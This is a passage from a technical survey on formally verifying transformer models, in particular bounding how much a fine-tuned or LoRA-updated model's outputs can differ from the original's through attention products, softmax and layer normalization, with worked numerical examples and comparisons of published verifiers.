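Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT with a baseline, the method of Shi and colleagues, on 140 tasks for each of 10 models. Eight models were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, trained on Yelp or on the SST collection of film reviews. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed BERT with four layers. BuFFeT gained little on one-layer models. On six-layer models, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times the baseline's with the rule-based version of BuFFeT and up to 3.6 times with the optimized version. On TinyBERT, it was up to about 2.7 times the baseline's. The rule-based version did worse than the baseline on a few tasks, and the optimized version did worse on one.

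The rule adds little time, but optimization is slow because each step repeats the whole bounding pass. The table gives average times in seconds for the SST models.

| Model | Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, rule-based | BuFFeT, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

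Across all ten models, the rule-based version took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the baseline, and the optimized version took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, derived the same family of blended planes in a different way. They observed that every blend of the two planes has the same average slack, so the average can't be used to choose a blend. Whether a proof succeeds depends on the slack at the worst input in the region, which varies from one property to the next. They therefore also tune the blends by gradient descent for each proof. As an alternative, they derived curved quadratic bounds with an average slack one third smaller than that of any plane, and used planes tangent to them. But a tangent plane loses that advantage, and the one tangent at the midpoint of the rectangle is the halfway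 blend.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on models with one to three layers, using 60 combinations of sentence and word position from Yelp and 50 from SST. Blended planes raised the average certified radius by 0.3 to 10 per cent, depending on the model and the measure of distance. On the three-layer Yelp model, they gave the largest radius in 58 of 60 cases. Tangent planes did worse than the baseline on the one-layer SST model. Checking one case at a fixed radius on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 for the baseline.

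These gains are averages over shallow models, while BuFFeT's much larger factor of 3.6 is a best case at six layers. Both groups found that the benefit grows with depth. A tighter bound on an early product narrows the ranges of the factors in every later product.

A verifier can also split the range of a factor. Halving the range of x halves the maximum slack in each half. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends branch and bound to multiplications, including those in vision transformers, and its method is now part of α,β-CROWN. But a score contains many products, and each split divides the range of only one factor.

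Optimization researchers call the two upper and two lower planes the McCormick envelope, after a 1976 paper. *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026), which uses the planes to set prices, points out that the error disappears if either factor's range shrinks to a single value, even if the other range stays wide.

### Subtracting one score from another

Comparing two similar models makes it possible to use products with one narrow range. Let q1 and k1 be a query and a key in f1, and q2 and k2 their counterparts in f2. Adding and subtracting q2·k1 gives

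q1·k1 − q2·k2 = (q1 − q2)·k1 + q2·(k1 − k2).

This is exact, and the same step produced the rule for linear layers. Both factors of each product on the left may vary widely over the input region, but each product on the right has one factor that is a change between the models, which is small if the update has had little effect so far. The slack of a plane is at most the product of the two factors' ranges, so it shrinks in proportion to that change.

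This example uses an attention head whose queries and keys have 64 coordinates, as in GPT-2, so each score is scaled by 1/√64 = 1/8. It assumes that every query and key entry lies between -1 and 1 in both models and differs between them by at most 0.01. The following figures are calculated directly, not produced by a tool.

- **Independent bounding:** each dot product lies between -64 and 64, so each score lies between -8 and 8. Subtracting the two ranges bounds the difference by ±16.
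- **The identity:** each of the 64 products in (q1 − q2)·k1 is at most 0.01 in size, so their sum is at most 0.64. The same holds for q2·(k1 − k2). Together they reach at most 1.28, and dividing by 8 bounds the difference by ±0.16.

The second bound is 100 times tighter and almost the best possible, because the scores differ by 0.1592 when every entry is 1 in f1 and 0.99 in f2. The relaxation also tightens by a factor of 100. A plane bounding the product of two entries between -1 and 1 can have a slack of 4, but the slack is at most 0.04 if one factor is instead a change between -0.01 and 0.01.

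The bound still depends on how large the queries and keys are. If their entries ranged from -10 to 10 and still changed by at most 0.01, the bound on the score difference would be ±1.6. A differential verifier therefore needs tight bounds on each model's own queries and keys, and better planes for single models would help tighten them in every block after the first. The advantage over independent bounding also shrinks as the update grows. In the original example, if entries could change by 1, the identity would give ±16, the same as independent bounding, and larger changes would make it worse. The verifier can calculate both bounds and keep the tighter one.

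The linear rule gives the changes q1 − q2 and k1 − k2. In the first block, both models receive the same vectors, so only the weight differences contribute. If a LoRA update does not change the key matrix, k1 − k2 is zero in this block, and the bound in the example halves to ±0.08. In later blocks the incoming vectors differ, so the keys differ even if the key matrix is the same in both models.

*Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network* (2026) uses a similar separation in a proof about transformers with nearby weights. It splits the difference between their attention outputs into an error from the parameters and an error from the inputs, which is zero in the first block. The bound has to hold for any two networks whose weights stay within given limits. A verifier can use ranges calculated for one pair of models and one input region, which will usually be much narrower.

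### A product rule for differential zonotopes

Athavale and colleagues describe differential zonotopes with rules for affine layers and ReLUs, and the identity suggests how to add a rule for products. Multiplying two zonotope entries gives a constant, terms with one shared variable, and terms with two. The verifier can keep the constant and the one-variable terms exactly and cover all the two-variable terms with one new variable.

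The coefficient of that new variable can be kept to at most the product of the two factors' radii (half the widths of their ranges). That product is 1 for two entries between -1 and 1, but only 0.01 for one such entry and a change between -0.01 and 0.01. The differential zonotope would therefore gain only a little slack at each product, as it does at a pair of unstable ReLUs. But the three zonotopes' shared list of variables would grow quickly, because a left-to-right model computes 5,050 scores per head for a text of 100 tokens, and each score could add several variables.

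Zonotopes can already handle attention in a single model. Bonaert and colleagues built a verifier that does this in 2021, and Huang and colleagues describe it as much more efficient than the method of Shi and colleagues but no better at proving properties. A differential version would combine existing parts, but it is harder to tell whether its bounds would stay tight after many products in a row. The closest evidence comes from a different architecture.

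### Gated products in recurrent networks

*DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) extended differential verification to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and pass a state from each step to the next. The LSTM, a common type, multiplies entries of this state by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each entry to keep. Both the gates and the state depend on the input, as queries and keys do.

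Let σ(x) be a gate in the original network, where σ is the sigmoid function, and let y be the state entry that it multiplies. If x changes by dx and y by dy, the product changes by

σ(x + dx)(y + dy) − σ(x)y = (σ(x + dx) − σ(x))·y + σ(x + dx)·dy.

This is the same identity as for attention scores. Because a gate is never negative, the expression increases with dy, so its extremes occur at the ends of dy's range, which leaves three variables instead of four.

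DiffRNN handles the remaining problem by using a numerical optimizer to search for the largest and smallest values of the expression, rather than by relaxing it with planes. Since the search may miss the true extremes, a solver called dReal checks whether the expression takes any value outside the proposed bounds. If it does, DiffRNN widens the bound by 0.01 and checks again.

As in the ReluDiff tests, the updated networks were copies rounded to 16 bits. DiffRNN proved 2,887 of 3,000 properties, while the single-network tools CROWN and POPQORN together proved 1,140. Most of these networks contain no gated products, but 600 of the properties concern LSTMs, which do. These LSTMs recognize human activities and have 3 or 11 time steps and 8 to 64 neurons. For all 600 properties, DiffRNN proved that the outputs, which typically range from -20 to 20, change by no more than 0.1, while POPQORN proved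 none. The listed average times for DiffRNN, about 3 to 10 hours, exceed the stated limit of 30 minutes per problem, so they may be totals for batches of 100.

DiffRNN failed to prove anything about LSTMs that read handwritten digits in 4, 7 or 14 steps. Its bounds on the difference between two networks became loose after two steps, and the wider intervals made the problem harder for dReal to solve. POPQORN could not prove that any two networks differed by 20 or less, although their outputs typically lie between -10 and 10. Mohammadinejad and colleagues conclude that DiffRNN gives tight bounds only for single-layer recurrent networks and sequences of up to 20 inputs.

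Part of this weakness comes from storing each difference as an interval, which loses cancellation that differential zonotopes would preserve. But attention is harder than an LSTM in one respect. An LSTM gate is at most 1, so multiplying by it never enlarges a change in the state, whereas queries and keys have no fixed limit, so a large key can turn a small change in a query into a large change in the score.

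## Softmax and the weighted sum of values

Any change in the attention scores passes through softmax before it reaches the rest of the model. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave the first token a weight of about 0.67. Raising the last score to 2 reduces that weight to about 0.42, even though the first token's score is unchanged.

A ReLU acts on one number at a time, so a verifier can relax each neuron separately. In softmax, each weight depends on every score in the row, because the denominator sums all their exponentials. The exponential also widens ranges, so a score between -8 and 8, as in the example with 64 coordinates, has an exponential between 0.0003 and 2,981. A verifier that relaxes the exponential, the division and the final product one after another adds slack at each step. It may also fail to account for each exponential appearing in both the numerator and the denominator.

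### Bounding softmax in one model

DeepT, the zonotope verifier that Bonaert and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), removes one of these steps by dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator:

softmax(s)ᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) = 1 / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ).

The right-hand side needs no product. It first subtracts scores, which can be done exactly with zonotopes, so anything that raises all the scores equally cancels before the first relaxation. However, it needs more exponentials, since a row of 100 tokens has 9,900 differences between distinct scores. DeepT also uses the fact that the weights sum to one (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022, *Are Transformers More Robust?*). Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times larger than those of earlier work. This is hard to reconcile with the less favourable assessment by Huang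 and colleagues. The disagreement may arise because the method of Shi and colleagues has several versions that differ greatly in precision.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, replaced straight-line bounds with curved ones. Over an interval, the exponential lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Replacing each exponential in DeepT's formula with that line makes the denominator too large, so the result is a lower bound on the weight. This bound is a convex function (one that curves upward), which standard optimization software can handle efficiently. They derived a second family of bounds from the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. Their bounds are tighter than the earlier linear ones.

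All these methods bound the weights first and consider what the weights are used for afterwards. *Vertex-Softmax*, from May 2026, reverses the order. Suppose a verifier wants to prove that one label always beats another. Working backward from the difference between their outputs, it finds a coefficient cⱼ for each token, the least that a full unit of attention on that token can add to the difference. Earlier steps have also given it a separate interval for each score. These intervals form the *score box*, and the verifier needs the smallest value of

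Σⱼ cⱼ · softmax(s)ⱼ

for any scores s in the box.

Because the weights are positive and sum to one, this expression is a weighted average of the coefficients. As one token's score rises, the average falls steadily if that token's coefficient is below the weighted average of the others, and rises steadily if it is above. Moving the score to at least one end of its interval therefore never increases the average. It follows that a minimum lies at a corner of the box, where every score is at its upper or lower limit.

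A row of K tokens has 2ᴷ corners, but the verifier only has to check K + 1 of them to find the minimum. Tokens with coefficients below the minimum average must take their highest scores, and tokens with coefficients above it must take their lowest. After sorting the tokens by coefficient, the verifier only has to find where the scores switch from high to low. For a row of 16 tokens, that means checking 17 corners instead of 65,536.

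For example, if three tokens have coefficients -1, 0 and 1 and scores that each lie between -1 and 1, the four candidates give 0, -0.68, -0.40 and 0, so the exact minimum is -0.68. Bounding each weight separately, between 0.06 and 0.79, gives a looser lower bound of -0.72 because it combines weights that no single set of scores can produce.

No sound method can improve on this result if it uses only the coefficients and the separate score intervals, because the worst corner is consistent with that information and any higher limit would be false there. A tighter bound needs extra information, such as which scores rise and fall together or how the scores relate to the values.

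### What exact softmax bounds achieved

*Vertex-Softmax* added the corner search to the single-network verifier CROWN and tested it on small image classifiers with one attention layer. These models split each MNIST digit into 16 or 49 patches and treat each patch as a token. The two-class models only distinguish 0 from 1. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the table shows the percentage of correctly classified images for which each verifier proved that the label stays the same when every pixel may change by up to the given amount.

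| Model | Pixel change | CROWN | With corner search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 2 classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 2 classes, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 2 classes, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| 10 classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gain is large on the easier, two-class task. With ten classes, the correct label must score higher than nine others instead of one, and both methods prove almost nothing at a pixel change of 0.03. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its chosen token must score higher than far more alternatives.

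On synthetic attention problems, the corner search proved 18.0 per cent of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7 per cent with 16, and none with 32, 64 or 128. The bounds of Wei and colleagues did worse at 4, 8 and 16 tokens and also proved nothing from 32 on. The problems became harder as the number of tokens grew, so these results do not show that softmax verification stops working at 32 tokens. The average margin left by the strongest attack fell from about 0.25 with 4 tokens to 0.01 with 128, so many of the longer cases were probably false or nearly false. The slack grew only from 0.46 to 0.54.

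The corner search is fast. On small synthetic attention blocks with 4 tokens and vectors of 32 numbers, it proved 50 per cent of cases in 0.04 seconds each, while a branch-and-bound verifier proved 29 per cent and took 395 seconds on average. But on one block with a residual connection, α-CROWN, which tunes its relaxations across the whole network, proved 41 per cent of cases and the corner search proved 34 per cent. On a full block with a feed-forward part, the corner search took about 0.0002 seconds per image, but preparing the score intervals and coefficients took about one second.

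With softmax solved exactly, most of the remaining slack has other causes. In a tiny test with one row of attention, the final bound was 0.205 too low, and bounding the values separately from the scores caused 0.157 of this. All these models had a single block, and *Vertex-Softmax* did not test deep transformers with layer normalization.

### How far two attention patterns can differ

Applying the corner search to each of two models and subtracting the results is independent bounding again. If every score can range from -8 to 8 and every value from -1 to 1, each head's output can come very close to -1 or 1. The bounds on the difference between the two models' outputs are then almost ±2, however small the update.

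A bound on the change in the scores gives a much better result. Suppose that no score differs by more than h between f1 and f2. The odds of a set of tokens are its total attention weight divided by the total weight of all the other tokens. Softmax divides every exponential by the same total, so the odds also equal the sum of the exponentials inside the set divided by the sum outside it. The update can change each exponential by a factor of at most exp(h). In the worst case, it multiplies the sum inside by exp(h) and divides the sum outside by exp(h), so the odds of any set change by a factor of at most exp(2h).

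The logarithm of the odds therefore moves by at most 2h. A set's weight is the sigmoid of its log-odds, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which is steepest where the weight is one half. The weight moves most when the log-odds go from −h to h, and then it changes by

σ(h) − σ(−h) = tanh(h/2).

This bounds the *total variation distance* between the two attention patterns, which is the largest difference in the total weight the two models give to any one set of tokens. If h stays the same, a longer text does not loosen the bound.

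The last step of the head multiplies the weights by the values. Let a1 and a2 be the attention weights in the two models, and v1 and v2 the values in one coordinate. Adding and subtracting the same term, as for the scores, gives

Σⱼ a1ⱼv1ⱼ − Σⱼ a2ⱼv2ⱼ = Σⱼ (a1ⱼ − a2ⱼ)v1ⱼ + Σⱼ a2ⱼ(v1ⱼ − v2ⱼ).

If the values in f1 lie in a range of width R, the first sum is at most R · tanh(h/2). Only the width matters, because both sets of weights sum to one. Adding 100 to every value, for example, would leave this sum unchanged. The second sum is an average of the changes in the values, so it can't exceed the largest change.

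In the earlier example, every query and key entry lay between -1 and 1 and changed by at most 0.01, which gave h = 0.16. The attention patterns can then differ by at most tanh(0.08), or about 0.08. If the values also lie between -1 and 1 and change by at most 0.01, the head's output changes by at most

2 × 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.17.

This bound is about 12 times tighter than ±2. But the changes going into the calculation were at most 0.01, so the bound on the change grew 17-fold in a single head.

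### Which part of the growth is real

Softmax causes hardly any of this growth. With values between -1 and 1, a score change of h moves the output by at most 2 tanh(h/2), which is always less than h, but only slightly when h is small. The growth comes from the dot product, which turns changes of 0.01 into a score change of 0.16. The change in the values adds the remaining 0.01.

The bound also isn't loose, given only these ranges. For example, two tokens can have opposite keys, and a query can agree in sign with the first key in half the coordinates and disagree in the other half, which makes the two scores almost equal. If the update moves each entry by 0.01, so that every agreeing product grows slightly in magnitude and every disagreeing one shrinks slightly, the first token's weight rises from 0.46 to 0.54. If the values are close to 1 and -1 and also move by 0.01, the output changes by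 0.168. A verifier that knows only the separate ranges therefore can't prove a limit below 0.168.

The bound is loose because it treats the ranges as independent. The worst case in this example requires a precise pattern of signs across all 64 coordinates of the query and both keys. In a real model, these entries come from fixed weight matrices and a shared input, so most such combinations cannot occur. If the signs of the changes were random, a typical score would move by about 0.014 instead of 0.16, and the output bound for that amount would be 0.024. These figures only estimate typical behaviour, and a proof still has to cover the worst input in the region.

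Shared generators could recover some of the difference. If the verifier keeps each score change as a formula in shared variables instead of an interval, it can subtract the formulas for two tokens. A change common to all the scores then cancels, as it does in softmax. For example, if an update raises every score by between 0.12 and 0.16, only the spread of 0.04 affects the weights. The bound on the difference between the attention patterns falls from 0.08 to tanh(0.01), which is about 0.01, and the output bound falls to 0.03.

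*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) preserves similar information for single models. It bounds softmax outputs in networks that control physical systems, using polynomials in a shared list of variables. When the verifier subtracts one output from another, it preserves the information that one tends to fall as the other rises, which separate intervals would lose. According to the paper, softmax had no earlier sound treatment for sets of inputs, but DeepT had a zonotope rule in 2021. The 2026 rule compares outputs within one model, and comparing outputs across two models would require them to share variables in the same way.

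Tighter bounds on the reference model's own attention weights also help, though heads that spread their attention evenly remain difficult. Suppose a verifier can prove that one token always receives at least 99 per cent of the attention in f1. With h = 0.16, its odds can fall from 99 to 1 to about 72 to 1 at worst, so it keeps at least 98.6 per cent. The attention patterns then differ by less than 0.004, and the bound on the head's output falls from 0.17 to below 0.02.

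At one fixed input, f1's scores are known numbers and f2's scores lie in a small box around them, so checking K + 1 corners gives the exact worst change for given values. This corner search doesn't extend directly to a whole region, because f1's scores vary there as well. With two tokens, a given score change has the most effect when the tokens share the attention almost equally, which usually happens in the middle of the region's score box rather than at a corner.

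Without some of these improvements, the change bound soon becomes useless. If the changes of up to 0.17 went straight into the queries, keys and values of a second head with the same ranges, the scores could change by up to 2.72. The output bound would then be 1.92, barely better than the ±2 from independent bounding. In a real transformer, other operations separate the two heads and may enlarge or shrink the change.

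### Differential softmax in software

Two related projects have worked on differential rules for the parts of softmax. The design notes for HexagonDiff, a tool for comparing two networks, describe pairs of inputs (x, y), one from each network. The ranges of x and y form a rectangle. Limits on the difference between x and y cut off two corners, where the values are too far apart to occur, and leave a hexagon. The tool would then look for linear bounds on exp(y) − α·exp(x) within this hexagon, where α allows for one network's outputs being consistently larger than the other's.

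The notes are unfinished. They give a formula for the upper bound on the exponential, but the code for the lower bound returns zeros and is marked "TODO". The rule for 1/x is only a sketch, and the softmax section is empty. HexagonDiff also removes the division from layer normalization because division would be hard to verify. Much of the work concerns token pruning, which speeds up a transformer by dropping less important tokens partway through. Comparing a pruned model with the original requires tracking which tokens remain, which isn't necessary for an ordinary LoRA update.

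The Python library boundlab has differential rules for the exponential, 1/x, products and softmax as well as for ReLU and tanh, and its source code uses them when comparing two models. Its guide, *Differential Verification with diff.zono3*, is out of date on this point, as it still states that only ReLU has a differential rule and that the library bounds softmax separately in each model.

The softmax rule in boundlab carries three expressions, for f1, f2 and their difference, through an exponential, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. Where possible, the expression for the difference reuses the variables that describe the slack in each model, so that this slack can cancel in later layers. After relaxing an exponential or a reciprocal, boundlab also subtracts the two models' separate expressions and, for each entry, keeps either that result or the differential bound, whichever is narrower.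 At these steps, the bound is therefore never wider than the one from subtraction.

This differential rule for softmax works, but its order of steps may lose precision. For single models, boundlab uses DeepT's formula, which subtracts scores first and avoids the product. The differential version starts with the exponentials of the scores. For example, if two tokens have scores between -8 and 8 that change by up to 0.16, plain intervals would let the exponential of one score change by about 441 and the reciprocal of the sum reach 1,490. Multiplying these limits gives a bound of more than 600,000 on the change in the weight, which can actually change by at most 0.08. Zonotopes with shared variables avoid some of this slack, but neither the guide nor the description of the softmax rule includes measurements on attention. A verifier could also calculate the tanh limit with very little computation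 and use it to cap the result.

The software's softmax rule also accepts only a two-dimensional table of scores, so several heads or texts would need separate treatment. According to the guide, a comparison can include differing weights only at the first linear layer. If that is still true, the library can't compare models whose LoRA update changes matrices in every block. The guide gives the exact formula for layers with different weights, so only the implementation is missing. The attention example in boundlab's documentation is for a single model with two tokens and vectors of three numbers, and the documentation recommends small input regions for models that rely heavily on softmax.

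### Replacing softmax with sparsemax

Another option is to build the model with *sparsemax*, which is easier to verify than softmax. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The threshold is set so that the resulting weights sum to one, as they do in softmax. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 1, 0 and 0. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, so a solver can represent it exactly by choosing which linear piece applies.

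Liao and colleagues did this for a transformer that predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane. Their encoding uses binary variables to sort the scores and mark which tokens receive any attention. The query-key products remain as quadratic constraints, so the solver has to handle nonlinear constraints as well as discrete choices. The one-layer sparsemax model predicted the direction correctly in 98.3 per cent of cases, compared with 98.0 per cent for its softmax counterpart. Both models used a simplified normalization without division.

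Exact verification was slow even at this size. The networks had about 1,600 neurons, and the inputs covered ten time steps with 14 measurements each. Liao and colleagues allowed only the last time step to vary, but this still produced about 2,500 yes-or-no variables. On five test inputs, the basic encoding took an average of 39 minutes, with a time limit of about an hour. Tighter initial bounds and a search that started close to the original input reduced the average to under four minutes, though in a later comparison some inputs still took more than an hour. Comparing two models this way would require encoding both, which would roughly double the number of yes-or-no variables. The result also would not apply to an existing language model trained with softmax, because replacing softmax produces a different model.

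A small update can also change sparsemax's output much more than softmax's. For example, if seven tokens have a score of 0.08 and seven have a score of -0.08, sparsemax divides all the attention equally among the first seven. An update that swaps the two scores changes each token's score by only 0.16, but it moves all the attention to the other seven tokens. With softmax, the same update reduces the first group's share only from 54 to 46 per cent.

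## Layer normalization, gated activations and residual connections

The worked example gave a change of up to 0.17. Before that change reaches a second attention head, a real transformer adds the first head's output to the token's vector and normalizes the result. Normalization can shrink the change more than tenfold or magnify it several hundred times, depending on a quantity that the verifier has to bound.

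Let x be a token's vector with d entries. Layer normalization computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ u/s + β, where u = x − mean(x) and s = √(‖u‖²/d + κ).

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the gains γ and the shifts β. The small constant κ is 10⁻⁵ in the models that Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse. The number s is the *spread* of the vector. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the shift:

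RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/s, where s = √(‖x‖²/d + κ).

In layer normalization, subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and the gains and shifts act like a weight matrix and a constant vector, so the rule for linear layers handles all three exactly. The division is harder because the standard deviation depends on the input, and through it every output entry depends on every input entry. Shi and colleagues bound the division as a chain of squares, a sum, a square root, a reciprocal and a product, and almost every step loosens the bounds.

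### How far apart two normalized vectors can be

Let u1 and u2 be the centred vectors in f1 and f2, with spreads s1 and s2. Then

‖u1/s1 − u2/s2‖ ≤ 2‖u1 − u2‖ / (s1 + s2).

To prove this, append one more entry, √(dκ), to both centred vectors and call the results w1 and w2. Their lengths are √d·s1 and √d·s2. Their difference is as long as u1 − u2, because the extra entries cancel. Let D be the distance between w1 and w2 after each has been scaled to length one. Expanding the squares gives

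‖w1 − w2‖² = (‖w1‖ − ‖w2‖)² + ‖w1‖·‖w2‖·D².

Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so D²/4 is at most 1, and multiplying the first term on the right by D²/4 cannot increase it. The right-hand side is therefore at least D²(‖w1‖ + ‖w2‖)²/4, so D is at most 2‖w1 − w2‖/(‖w1‖ + ‖w2‖). Multiplying by √d and dropping the extra entry gives the bound. The same proof works for RMSNorm, with x in place of u.

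The bound is exact when the two spreads are equal and loose when the update mainly stretches the vector. For example, if u2 is twice u1, the normalized vectors are almost identical, but the bound still allows them to differ by two thirds of their length.

The earlier examples limited the change in each entry instead of the length of the whole vector. For entry i, adding and subtracting the same term gives

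u1ᵢ/s1 − u2ᵢ/s2 = (u1ᵢ − u2ᵢ)/s1 + (u2ᵢ/s2)·(s2 − s1)/s1.

The two models' spreads differ by at most ‖u1 − u2‖/√d, the root mean square of the changes. A lower limit on the reference model's spread therefore gives a lower limit on the updated model's.

Suppose that d is 1,024, as in GPT-2 Medium, and that no entry of x changes by more than 0.17. Subtracting the mean can at most double the change in a single entry, to 0.34, while the root mean square of the changes across all entries stays at or below 0.17. If s1 is 10 and the normalized entry in f2 lies between -3 and 3, that entry changes by at most (0.34 + 3 × 0.17)/10 = 0.085. Even this cautious bound is half the 0.17 limit on changes to the entries of x.

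If the verifier cannot rule out a spread near zero, only κ limits the magnification. The square root of 10⁻⁵ is about 0.0032, so the division may magnify a change by a factor of about 316. The division does magnify changes that much around a vector whose entries are all equal, so this figure is not an artefact of the proof. In the example, the bound would rise from 0.085 to 269.

Layer normalization also limits the size of its normalized entries. The d entries sum to zero and their squares average at most one, so no entry can exceed √(d − 1) in size, whatever the spread of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues use this cap to keep bounds from growing without limit across successive normalizations. With 1,024 entries, each normalized entry lies between -32 and 32, so the two models can differ by at most 64 in any entry. A normalized entry typically has a size of about 1, so a bound of 64 is useful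 only for preventing numeric overflow.

A differential verifier could also keep more than a single number. In the formula for one entry, the first term is the change multiplied by 1/s1. If s1 lies between 9 and 11, 1/s1 lies between 0.091 and 0.111, so the verifier can scale the differential zonotope by about 0.101 and cover the remainder with a small new variable. This keeps the shared variables, so changes can still cancel in later layers.

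### Proving that the spread is large

Boxes are bad at ruling out a small spread. As Shi and colleagues explain, the lower bound on a number's square is zero when the number's range includes zero. When many entries have such ranges, the lower bound on the spread falls close to zero and the upper bound on the output becomes very large. The true spread could be that small only if all the entries were close to their mean at the same time.

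Enclosing a Euclidean ball in a box can greatly loosen the lower bound on a vector's standard deviation. If a vector has 768 normally distributed entries with a standard deviation of 1, moving it by a Euclidean distance of up to 1 can lower that standard deviation by at most 1/√768, to 0.96. The smallest box around this region lets every entry move by up to 1 at once, so the standard deviation can fall to about 0.39. With a distance of 2, it can fall to 0.93 in the ball and 0.11 in the box.

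A verifier that uses zonotopes can avoid most of this loss. A vector is at least as long as its component along any fixed direction, and that component is a linear formula in the shared variables. The verifier can choose the direction of the zonotope's centre and use the formula's minimum as a lower bound on the vector's length. For the region above, this again gives 0.96. The method works well when the vector keeps roughly the same direction over the input region, but becomes weak when slack from earlier layers makes the zonotope wide in every direction.

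The spread of real activations appears to be well above zero. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports the lengths of token vectors in GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 text sequences. The first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, and the vectors of other tokens are nearly ten times shorter. Dividing these lengths by √1,024 gives root mean squares of about 110 for the first token and 11 for the others. The root mean square is an upper limit on the spread, because it also includes the mean, but the two are close if the mean is small. In that case, normalization would divide changes by about 11 at an ordinary token. However, these measurements come from sampled text, and a proof needs a lower limit on the spread for every vector in the input region.

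### Verifying a model without the division

Most transformer verifiers have avoided the problem by changing the model. Shi and colleagues trained versions of their sentiment classifiers whose layer normalization subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table compares these with standard versions. The third column gives the average distance to the nearest real word that changes the label, and the fourth gives the average certified radius. Both are Euclidean distances in the embedding space.

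| Model | Accuracy | Nearest label-changing word | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer, standard | 91.7% | 15.4 | 0.019 |
| Yelp, 1 layer, no division | 91.5% | 1.0 | 0.483 |
| Yelp, 2 layers, standard | 92.0% | 15.5 | 0.002 |
| Yelp, 2 layers, no division | 91.5% | 1.1 | 0.149 |
| SST, 1 layer, standard | 83.0% | 15.6 | 0.013 |
| SST, 1 layer, no division | 83.2% | 0.7 | 0.454 |

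Accuracy hardly changes, and the certified radius of the one-layer Yelp model grows 25-fold. But the nearest label-changing word is also 15 times closer, so these are different models, possibly with embeddings on different scales. A fairer measure is the share of the distance to that word that the verifier can prove safe, which rises from about 0.1 per cent to 48 per cent.

Later work still uses this simplification. The eight standard transformers that Liu and colleagues verified in 2026 normalize without the variance, and HexagonDiff also drops the division. *STR-Cert* (2024), a verifier for models that read text in images, only subtracts the mean, which makes the layer linear and its bounds exact. Liao and colleagues considered a linear normalization, a quadratic one, and none.

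Such a proof applies to the simplified model and does not directly apply to a deployed model that divides. A developer also cannot simply delete the division from a trained model, since Baroni and colleagues found that removing every normalization at once damages GPT-2 beyond repair. The mismatch is worse for differential verification, because a tool that removes the division from f1 and f2 compares two functions that nobody runs. The deployed models may differ by more or less than these functions do, since dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies a change and dividing by a large one shrinks it.

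Zhang and colleagues keep the division. They represent sets of activations by zonotopes with polynomial terms and extra constraints, and use the √(d − 1) cap to tighten the result of each normalization. In one test, on the smallest GPT-2 with full-width normalization, they check whether a token still attends most to the same token when every embedding entry can change by up to 0.001. In the first layer, they prove this in 70.2 per cent of cases, while an attack finds no violation in 72.7 per cent. The general-purpose method CROWN proves it in 43.5 per cent.

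Zhang and colleagues' results for deeper layers have weaker support. In the second layer, their method certifies 47.9 per cent of cases, while 78.1 per cent survive the attack. To verify deeper layers, they replace the earlier ones with a linear approximation, estimate its error from samples, and multiply that estimate by a safety factor. A sample can miss the worst input, so these certificates are not sound in the sense used here, although attacks on 450 cases found no counterexample. A closed-form error bound exists, but on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate.

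### Training the division away

A developer who wants the proof to cover the deployed model can deploy one whose normalizations do not divide by a value computed from the input. Baroni and colleagues turned all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, into such models. They replaced the standard deviation in one normalization with a fixed number, its average over a batch of text, and trained the model briefly until its performance recovered before moving on to the next normalization. An added training penalty kept the standard deviations of different tokens similar. The process took 300 to 800 training steps, depending on the model's size.

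Cross-entropy loss measures how little probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. On a filtered version of The Pile, a text collection, the models without normalization had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best model with normalization, and further training did not close the gap. The new models were also overconfident. On the unfiltered collection, the largest one had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although their median losses were similar (1.09 and 1.01). A tiny number of sequences caused the whole increase in the average. These failures may occur because a fixed divisor doesn't limit the size of an unusual vector before it reaches the output matrix. A fixed divisor makes worst-case bounds easier to compute, but it may also make the true worst case more extreme.

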